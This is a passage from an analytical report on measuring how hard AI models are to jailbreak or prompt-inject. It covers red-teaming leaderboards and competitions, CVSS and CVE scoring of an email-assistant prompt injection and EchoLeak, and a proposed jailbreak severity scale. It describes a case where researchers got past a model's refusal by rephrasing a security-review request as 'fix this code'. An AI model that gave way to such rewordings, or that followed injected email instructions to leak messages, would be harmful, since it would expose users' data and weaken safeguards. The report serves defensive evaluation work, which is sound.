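The ranking of the models is the same in both columns, and Timm and colleagues found that it stayed the same whenever they changed the settings. The size of the gap between the models is less certain. Screening makes the two weaker models several times cheaper to break but leaves the $14,200 limit unchanged. According to the formula, the limit could stay the same only if nearly every combination passed the screening, which is hard to believe for models on which no combination proved universal.

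The limit therefore seems to be based on the attacker paying for about 103 attempts on each combination, although most combinations would fail after eight. With eight attempts per combination at the same price per attempt, the limit would be about $1,100. That is still higher than any of the screening attacker's prices for Grok or Gemini in the table, but the gap would shrink from the more than hundredfold that FAR.AI advertises to between ten- and twentyfold. The true gap could be much larger, because $1,100 would also be only a lower limit.

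Results for individual domains are less stable than the overall ranking. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. But in the estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The launch post describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report counts a jailbreak that works in any one domain, and it found none for biology on Grok 4.5.

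### Why FAR.AI calls it a floor

The prices are for a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build something similar, and Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for such attackers only as a relative comparison. The prices also exclude the attacker's working time and the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes.

Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. About one in 16 random combinations was universal against Grok, compared with more than three-quarters of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were one in 56 and nearly half. The expert hadn't even tailored the combinations to a particular model, and an attacker with the same experience would hardly need to search. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks.

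The most important omission is attacks that adjust in response to what the model does. Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance, because running adaptive ones across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test therefore provides the weakest evidence about the two models that passed it.

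The automated judges add some error in the same direction. People checked 600 responses and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The real effect may be smaller, because the checked sample for Grok and Gemini contained roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, while a strong jailbreak produces mostly flagged ones.

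FAR.AI therefore presents passing its tests as only a minimum standard. Failing them is still a useful finding, because it shows definitively that a model can be broken with techniques that other companies already defend against. These prices don't apply to the newer models that all four companies have released since July, but FAR.AI plans to update the results as new models appear.

### Competitions

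A company can also invite the public to attack its model. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, runs an online arena with more than 23,000 red-teamers. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results that opened in December 2026, the arena has held 19 competitions, and people have had 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

A crowd has ideas that a small team wouldn't think of. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, whereas a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

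If a large competition fails to break a system, *d* was probably higher than it would have been for one tester, but it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of entrants. People who read the same forums try similar things, and a prize for each success gives them a reason to concentrate on the easiest targets.

Counts of successful attacks are also hard to compare. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition found 265 against one defence and 178 against another. The second defence was not necessarily safer, because people may have spent less time on it. To calculate success rates, we would need to know how many attempts each defence faced.

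Organisers can reuse the attacks from a competition to test models, as Gray Swan does. Every model then faces the same attacks, which makes the comparison fairer. But competitors developed those attacks against the models available at the time. Nobody has adapted them to models released later, so a later model may look more robust than it would in a new competition.

### When testers disagree

FAR.AI and AISI got very different results for OpenAI's models. AISI had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. OpenAI published a safety document, called a system card, with GPT-5.6. According to a summary of it by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some in only hours. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after the system card appeared and found none.

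Both can be right, because AISI's experts could invent new attacks and adjust them, while FAR.AI ran 1,500 prepared combinations. For GPT-5.6, AISI also had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside knowledge or access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses before FAR.AI's test, and the two organisations may define "universal" differently.

FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 is probably the better guide to what a criminal with an ordinary account and a list of public techniques could do. AISI's is better for judging what a skilled group could do with months to study the system. A reader might conclude from FAR.AI's result alone that the model was very secure, or from AISI's alone that its safeguards were useless.

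Red-teaming results for two models are therefore comparable only to the extent that the two searches were similar. If one company gives testers two weeks and a detailed description of its filters, and another gives them two days and an ordinary user account, the first company's model may look worse because the company allowed a more thorough search. Readers can allow for these differences only if the report states how many people searched, for how long, with what experience and access, and whether they stopped after the first success.

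### Can a test that everything fails rank anything?

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. One objection is that an attacker with enough skill, time and computing power can break any current system. Every product would then fail a test that assumes attackers with unlimited resources, so the results wouldn't help a company choose between them.

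The objection is right about ranking, and evaluators can address it by stating the attacker's budget. Carlini and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that a defence needs a threat model with reasonable limits on the attacker, since an unlimited attacker could tamper with the model itself. Cryptographers have long assumed such limits. Anyone could in principle break most ciphers by trying every key, but people trust a good cipher because this would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept that kind of security, but they don't think a defence deserves the same trust if a cluster of graphics chips can overcome it in a day.

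Gray Swan's results show that a test with a stated limit on attacks can clearly separate systems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That difference matters to a company choosing a model for an email assistant.

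The figures hold only for 15 attacks, though. If attacks succeed independently, 2.3% within 15 attacks could become as much as 90% within 1,500, and the ranking of two systems could reverse. Testers should therefore report results for several numbers of attacks, up to the most that a likely attacker could make.

Unlimited testing is still useful for deciding whether to rely on a defence at all. Suppose the company behind the email assistant pays a red team $20,000 for two weeks' work, and the team finds nothing. That result is reassuring if the likely attackers would spend only an evening trying to read a stranger's mail. But if one customer's mailbox contains the terms of a merger, a thief might make millions from it and could afford to search for much longer than two weeks. For that customer, the company would do better to assume that an attack exists and stop the assistant from sending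 mail without approval.

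## Software severity scores applied to language models

Once a red team has found an email that makes the assistant leak messages, the company has to decide how urgently to deal with the flaw. For an ordinary software flaw, it would normally start from a severity score between 0 and 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the system. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many vulnerability records still use version 3.1, whose formula is short enough to work through by hand.

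### How CVSS turns ratings into a number

In version 3.1, an analyst rates the flaw on eight base metrics. All of them except scope have a number for each possible rating:

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
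| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

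Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody tampers with the data, and availability means that the system keeps working. If the scope changes, a requirement for low privileges counts as 0.68 and a requirement for high privileges counts as 0.5.

The first four numbers determine the exploitability *E*, and the last three determine the combined loss *L*:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot AV \cdot AC \cdot PR \cdot UI \qquad L = 1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

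The impact is 6.42*L* if the scope is unchanged. If it changes, the impact is

$$7.52\,(L-0.029)-3.25\,(L-0.02)^{15}$$

The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is zero. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

The constants in the formula come from expert judgement. FIRST's specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until each combination of ratings produced a score in its group or within 0.5 points of it. A score of 8 therefore means experts would consider the flaw serious, not that it would do twice as much damage as a flaw with a score of 4.

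### Scoring the email assistant

Five of the ratings for the email assistant are easy to assign, and the other three are debatable. The attacker works over a network and needs no account. The loss of confidentiality is high, because private messages reach a stranger. The loss of integrity is low, because the assistant sends a message that the user didn't ask for, and availability is not affected.

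*Attack complexity* is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if the attack can't succeed at will and takes measurable effort. An email that works once in 1,000 attempts seems to fit "high", but an attacker who can send thousands of emails can expect to succeed eventually, which is an argument for "low".

*User interaction* is "required" if a user has to act before the attack can work. The user has to ask for a summary of the day's mail, but people buy the assistant for summaries, so the attacker doesn't need to trick anyone into asking for one.

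*Scope* depends on where one security authority ends and another begins. The assistant acts with the user's permissions, so an analyst could treat it and the mailbox as one system and score the scope as unchanged. But in FIRST's example, a database belongs to an application's scope because no other application uses it. Other programs also use the mailbox, which suggests that the scope changes.

These three choices allow eight combinations, with the following scores:

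| Attack complexity | User interaction | Scope changed | Scope unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Low | Required | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| High | None | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| High | Required | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the top score, *E* is 3.89, *L* is 0.66 and the impact is 4.72. The sum of *E* and the impact, multiplied by 1.08, is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

Two competent analysts could therefore agree about what the email does, yet one could score the flaw 9.3 (critical) and the other 5.9 (medium). If the company fixes critical flaws within a week and medium ones within three months, the choice of score matters more to its users than most of the testing in earlier sections.

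Simpler scales can have the same problem. Red Hat rates flaws in its AI models on four levels. A flaw that lets an attacker easily read other users' data is "critical" if it needs no user interaction and "important" if it does. The email flaw's rating on that scale would depend on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) removes some of the ambiguity. It specifies that attack complexity doesn't depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. A separate metric, *attack requirements*, covers attacks that may take several launches to succeed. The specification's example is a race condition, where success depends on the timing of events that the attacker doesn't fully control. A model's random sampling of tokens is similar enough that "present" seems the right rating for this metric. User interaction now has a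 middle value, "passive", for users who trigger an attack involuntarily while using a product normally. Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric, and analysts instead rate losses to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately.

### Why the score is not a risk estimate

No base metric measures the chance that an attack works. In version 3.1, changing the attack complexity from low to high lowers the top score from 9.3 to 7.5, and high is the highest setting. An email that works half the time and one that works once in a million attempts could both get 7.5. If the same number of each were sent and each success did the same harm, the first would be expected to do 500,000 times as much harm as the second.

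The formula also adds exploitability to impact, whereas a risk estimate multiplies likelihood by harm. A flaw that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability without a change of scope scores 9.8 if it is as easy as possible to exploit. It still scores 6.0 if the attacker needs physical access, an administrator's privileges, another person's help and luck.

Analysts can refine the base score with two optional groups of metrics. In version 3.1, the temporal group covers whether exploit code exists, whether a patch is available, and how well confirmed the report is. Each metric multiplies the score by a number between 0.91 and 1. With all three multipliers at their lowest, the score falls by about 20%, from 9.3 to 7.4.

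The environmental metrics let a customer adjust the score to its own situation. Suppose one customer's mailbox holds lunch invitations and another's holds the terms of a merger. If the first rates its need for confidentiality as low and the second rates it as high, the first customer's score falls from 9.3 to 7.6 and the second's rises to 10. The merger terms could easily be worth 10,000 times as much as the lunch invitations, but the scores differ by only 2.4 points.

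CVSS is meant to measure only severity, so none of this is a defect in the scale. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST places the number of affected customers and the financial losses outside the system's scope. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests combining the CVSS score with an attack success rate to estimate risk. This counts the ease of the attack twice, because the CVSS score already includes exploitability.

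### Harmful answers score zero

If a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the attacker has read no secret data, changed no files and left the service running. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are therefore all rated "none", which gives a severity score of 0.

An analyst could try to avoid this result by stretching the definition of integrity. FIRST's description of a high loss of integrity includes "a complete loss of protection", and a model's refusals are arguably a form of protection. If integrity is the only loss, the scope is unchanged and the exploitability ratings are as severe as possible, the jailbreak scores 5.3 for a low loss of integrity and 7.5 for a high one. Either score would be the same whether the model gave instructions for making a nerve agent or for picking a lock.

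Red Hat classifies unintended model behavior as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability if it doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak with potentially fatal consequences can therefore fall outside the severity scale.

CVSS version 4.0 lets a customer rate danger to people when a loss of integrity or availability could predictably injure someone, as when an attacker stops a medical device from working. This rating fits weapon instructions from a chatbot poorly, because the chatbot keeps working and any injury depends on what the reader does later. Rating such an answer requires a different kind of scale, such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

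### The same model in different products

The consequences of a successful prompt injection depend on what the model can do. The next table gives CVSS 3.1 scores for three invented products built on the same model. All three scores assume low attack complexity, required user interaction and unchanged scope.

| Product | What the attacker achieves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | A false summary | 4.3 |
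| Email assistant | Theft of private messages | 7.1 |
| Coding agent that can run any command | Control of a developer's computer | 8.8 |

It is unclear which of these scores the model itself should get. A base score should assume the reasonable worst case across the environments where people use the component, and for a general-purpose model that is probably the coding agent or something worse. Nearly every model that developers can connect to tools would then get a high score for prompt injection, so the score wouldn't help anyone choose between models.

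### When a prompt injection gets a CVE identifier

Severity scores usually appear in records of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described in the first section, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Several hundred organisations can assign these identifiers, including many companies that assign them for their own products.

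The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions that allow a violation of a security policy. If the supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other organisations should agree. The email assistant's flaw would qualify because it exposes private messages to a stranger. A jailbreak that only produces harmful text probably wouldn't, because behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

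Another rule limits what counts as a vulnerability once the company adds a filter. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A reworded email that passes the filter might not get a new identifier, even though users lose just as many messages. The number of CVE records for a product is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks work against it.

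An AI working group in the CVE Program drafted a guide to these decisions in 2025. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that the problems usually come from how products use a model, and less often from the model itself.

NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes models, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It compares a manipulated model to the database in an SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passes it unsafe queries. NVIDIA argues that a CVE record should help users find and fix a specific weakness, while susceptibility to hostile inputs is a property of machine learning in general. It allows one possible exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and replace the file that contains the backdoor.

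NVIDIA is right that application developers can often do the most about prompt injection. For example, the email assistant's developers could require the user's approval before it sends anything. But NVIDIA overlooks how much models differ when it attributes susceptibility to models in general. In the Gray Swan tests described earlier, prompt injection succeeded about 40 times as often against one of NVIDIA's own models as against one of Google's. A developer who switched from the NVIDIA model to the Google one would remove a large part of the problem without changing the application.

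Even so, a CVE record would be a poor way to report that difference. It lists product versions as affected or unaffected, and both models would count as affected. A published success rate, with the number of attempts and the test conditions, would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

Prompt injections are also hard to count using CVE records. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw, has an entry for them, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which 29 CVE records cited in November 2026. But according to the entry's guidance, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong under other entries. EchoLeak's record cites a general entry for injection flaws. To find AI-related flaws disclosed between 2021 and 2025, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents that sorts records into attacks on models,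 supply-chain problems and flaws unrelated to AI.

### Real flaws with several scores

EchoLeak shows that professional analysts do disagree about these ratings. The record in the public database of GCVE (2025) contains two version 3.1 scores for it:

| | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| All other metrics | Same | Same |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

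Microsoft's ratings happen to match those behind the email assistant's highest score. Changing only the scope would lower the 9.3 to 8.2, and changing only the integrity rating would lower it to 8.6. The record contains no reasons for either organisation's choices. Both rated attack complexity as low and user interaction as none, so they agreed on two of the three ratings that seemed likely to cause disagreement for the email assistant.

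In its temporal ratings, Microsoft also reported that no exploit code was available and that an official fix existed. The 9.3 doesn't include these ratings. Including them would lower the score to 8.1, below the critical range.

The score had little practical use for Microsoft's customers. The security company Field Effect reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft published the record in June. A customer could use the score to reconsider whether to trust Copilot with confidential files, but not to decide which patch to install first.

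The record also includes an estimate from EPSS, a separate system that predicts how likely it is that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026, EPSS put the chance at 7.2% for EchoLeak, higher than for about 94% of the flaws it covers. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, so the attack should no longer work even if someone tried it. Combining the severity score of 9.3 with the 7.2% would therefore measure a risk that had already passed.

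The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records its judgements separately instead of combining them into one number. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could be automated, and that the technical impact was total. This lets readers see which part of the assessment has gone out of date.

Scores can also depend on the version of CVSS. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry lists these two flaws from November 2026:

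| Flaw | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring product's chat assistant reveals its hidden instructions | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| An open-source tool, DeepSeek-Reasonix, puts untrusted text into its prompt | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The second flaw scores two points higher than the first in version 3.1 and is equally severe in version 4.0. Its score also looks low. The analysts rated all three losses as low, but the record links to a write-up whose file name includes "command execution". If an attacker can run any command on a developer's computer, all three losses should be rated high, and the version 3.1 score would be 8.8.

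Readers will have fewer chances to spot such disagreements. Until April 2026, NIST scored every flaw submitted to its database, even if the organisation that assigned the identifier had already scored it. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score in those cases, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). For a flaw like EchoLeak, the only score might now come from the company that sells the product.

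### A test with 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether existing scales can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to copy a model, and poisoned training data. They scored all 56 under CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC (which CISA used for EchoLeak).

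Mansour Bahar and Wazan used several severity schemes, including CVSS, to score attacks on language models. They thought that experts would need months or even years to rate the attacks, so they had three AI systems do it: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. They averaged the three ratings for each factor and reviewed the reasoning behind them. The scores varied little from one attack to another, though schemes with more general factors separated the attacks somewhat better than schemes with fixed categories, such as CVSS. They concluded that language models need new metrics.

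Some of this uniformity follows from the CVSS formula. Many attacks on a hosted model work over a network and need no special access, no favorable conditions and no help from another user. If the scope is also unchanged, only the ratings for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability can vary, and their combinations produce ten different scores in version 3.1.

The raters may also be responsible for the uniform scores. Language models could easily give similar ratings to attacks they know little about, and averaging the three models' ratings hides any disagreement among them. Determining whether the scales or the raters caused the uniformity would require a study with human experts.

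To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the same systems rate nine older software flaws that already had official ratings. The AI ratings matched 66 of the 68 official CVSS ratings. One of the two mismatches raised the score of a 2019 flaw from 7.2 to 9.8, because the AI systems rated the privileges an attacker needs as "none" and the official rating is "high". The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments. That could explain a change in a flaw's exploitation status, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference in required privileges.

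The close match is probably less impressive than it looks. The official CVSS ratings for these flaws had been on the internet for years, so the models may have seen them in training, and Perplexity can search the web. The SSVC results support this suspicion, because official SSVC ratings are less widely available and the AI systems matched only 27 of 36. SSVC may simply be harder to apply, but either way the check doesn't show that the systems can reliably rate a new attack on a language model.

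### An extension for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents, which pursue goals by planning, using tools and drawing on memory. Version 0.8, from 2026, starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for any mitigations in place.

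This could help distinguish flaws that look the same under CVSS but occur in agents with very different amounts of freedom, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about the CVSS score it starts from. Two analysts who agree on all ten characteristics may still get different results because only one of them counts asking for a summary as user interaction.

The flaw is also hard to classify. OWASP divides the risks of agents into ten categories, roughly in order of severity. The email attack fits the first category, "tool misuse", because it makes the assistant misuse a legitimate tool. It also fits the tenth, "goal and instruction manipulation", because it does this by replacing the user's instructions with the attacker's. OWASP acknowledges that these categories often overlap.

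The order of the categories comes from experts' assessments, and an appendix reports a survey of the project's contributors. Such a survey can show that practitioners agree about what worries them. To find out whether agents with higher scores cause more damage, researchers would have to compare the scores with records of real incidents.

AIVSS also comes with a warning about ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose one agent gets "medium" on two characteristics, and another gets "none" on one and "high" on the other. If none, medium and high count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the two agents tie. If medium counts as 0.4, the second agent scores higher, and if it counts as 0.6, the first does. The ranking therefore depends on the value assigned to "medium", which was chosen for convenience.

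## Severity scales made for jailbreaks

A jailbreak that only produces harmful text scores 0 on CVSS, so measuring its severity requires a different scale. As of June 2026, AI companies and governments had not agreed on one. That month, the US government treated a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

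On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for dangerous hacking help.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past these safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 and then to the Treasury secretary. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

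On June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the US, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The Commerce Department let a limited number of trusted users return to Mythos 5 on June 26, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it may not hold for a reworded version.

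### How bad was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she describes it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

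On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. The company's later post adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code showing the same exploit.

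These retests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because flaws that weaker models can find don't show whether "fix this code" would also make Fable 5 find a difficult flaw that no other available model can find. Anthropic's post also gives no success rates. If Fable 5 found a flaw on every attempt and a weaker model found it once in 50 attempts, both models could find it, but Fable 5 would be much more useful to an attacker.

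The government explained its view in less detail. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but according to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the national security concern. Two weeks later, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested. On the public evidence, what Amazon demonstrated was probably minor, but it is unknown what a more determined user could have done with the technique.

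Severity was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to The Decoder, officials also complained that Anthropic had released the model without waiting for a new government clearinghouse that could have approved it. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem. Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part.

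A month later, the government reacted very differently to another model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9 with the White House's approval, although AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in it within hours (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). OpenAI had first limited access at the government's request, and it may have fixed some of the jailbreaks before the launch. Still, a universal jailbreak is normally worse than a narrow one, so severity alone doesn't easily explain the two decisions.

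### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

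| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes much skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
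| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If the capability gain is 0, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

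The rater can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons a rater might raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to block it. Or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous in combination with other unsolved problems.

A ban on lowering the level makes sense because a developer that rates its own model has more to gain from a low rating than a high one. But the ban offers only limited protection because the developer can still score the four axes low before adding them up.

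### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. Every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0. The rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because the rater is making a new assessment against newer tools.

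This is the right way to count for a risk estimate, because the harm a jailbreak causes is the difference between what attackers do with it and what they would have done without it. But a rating can go out of date quickly, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

### Who sets the baseline

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get, including other widely available AI models. Counting rival models is reasonable, since attackers can use them too. But if every developer reasons this way, each can give a low severity rating to a weakness that all their models share.

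If two companies release equally capable models at the same time, and one jailbreak makes both models write a new kind of attack, each company could argue that its own model adds nothing because attackers could use the other one. Both would then rate the jailbreak at 0, even though blocking it on both models would prevent the attacks. To avoid this, raters could exclude from the baseline any help that a rival model gives only when jailbroken, and could jointly rate jailbreaks that affect several companies' models.

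The choice of test cases also matters. Reproducing a particular finding is a narrow test of a weaker model, and it can be easier than making the original finding if the tester tells the model where to look. A fairer comparison would give the jailbroken model and the existing tools the same fresh code, with flaws of varying difficulty, and count the flaws each finds in a fixed number of attempts.

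### Does adding the scores make sense?

Adding can suit a scale whose levels grow exponentially. Expected harm is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose a jailbreak scores *c*, *b*, *e* and *d* on the four axes, and each point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor *k*. The harm is then proportional to

$$k^c \cdot k^b \cdot k^e \cdot k^d = k^{\,c+b+e+d}$$

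If *k* were 2 and each level covered three points, for example, each level would be eight times as serious as the one below.

Anthropic offers no data to show that a point is worth the same on every axis. Suppose a point of breadth multiplies the harm by ten and a point of discoverability only doubles it. If one jailbreak scores two points more on breadth and another scores two points more on discoverability, they get the same total, but the first is 25 times as dangerous. On a scale where each level is five times as serious as the last, they should be two levels apart.

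Adding the factors can also give a high score to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing, whereas multiplying them would give zero. The special rule for a capability gain of 0 fixes this, but it makes the difference between 0 and 1 very important. Anyone might think of typing "fix this code", so Amazon's technique would score high on discoverability, and perhaps on breadth too. It is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but if the gain is 1, all the other points count and the level could be much higher.

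Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about capability gain, so CJS would not have settled their argument. But with it, they would have known to test whether the technique got more out of Fable 5 than attackers could get elsewhere.

### Overlapping axes and unreliable techniques

The draft defines its axes to limit overlap. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. The ease rating also applies to an attacker who already has the technique, so the difficulty of finding it counts only under discoverability.

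The scores will still tend to rise together, because a simple prompt is both easy to use and easy to find. Both properties lead to more attacks, so this is not necessarily a mistake. Double counting happens when a single fact changes two scores for the same reason. For example, a technique that works for all five steps of an attack is broader than one that works for a single step, and it probably also takes the attacker further.

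Unreliable jailbreaks could similarly lose points twice. In the outline Anthropic published on June 30, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores low on ease. In the July draft, a jailbreak whose outputs are mostly useless scores lower on capability gain if only an expert can tell which ones work.

How much unreliability protects people depends on whether the attacker can easily check the output. Suppose one in 50 outputs is a working exploit. An attacker with a copy of the target software can have a program test 200 outputs with almost no human effort, which gives a 98% chance that at least one works. An attacker who gets a single try at a live system before its defenders notice has a 2% chance. CJS would be easier to apply consistently if it specified the number of attempts and whether the attacker can test the results. Under the draft, a rater can already raise the level for a sufficiently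 dangerous output, even if the technique is unreliable.

### Other scales

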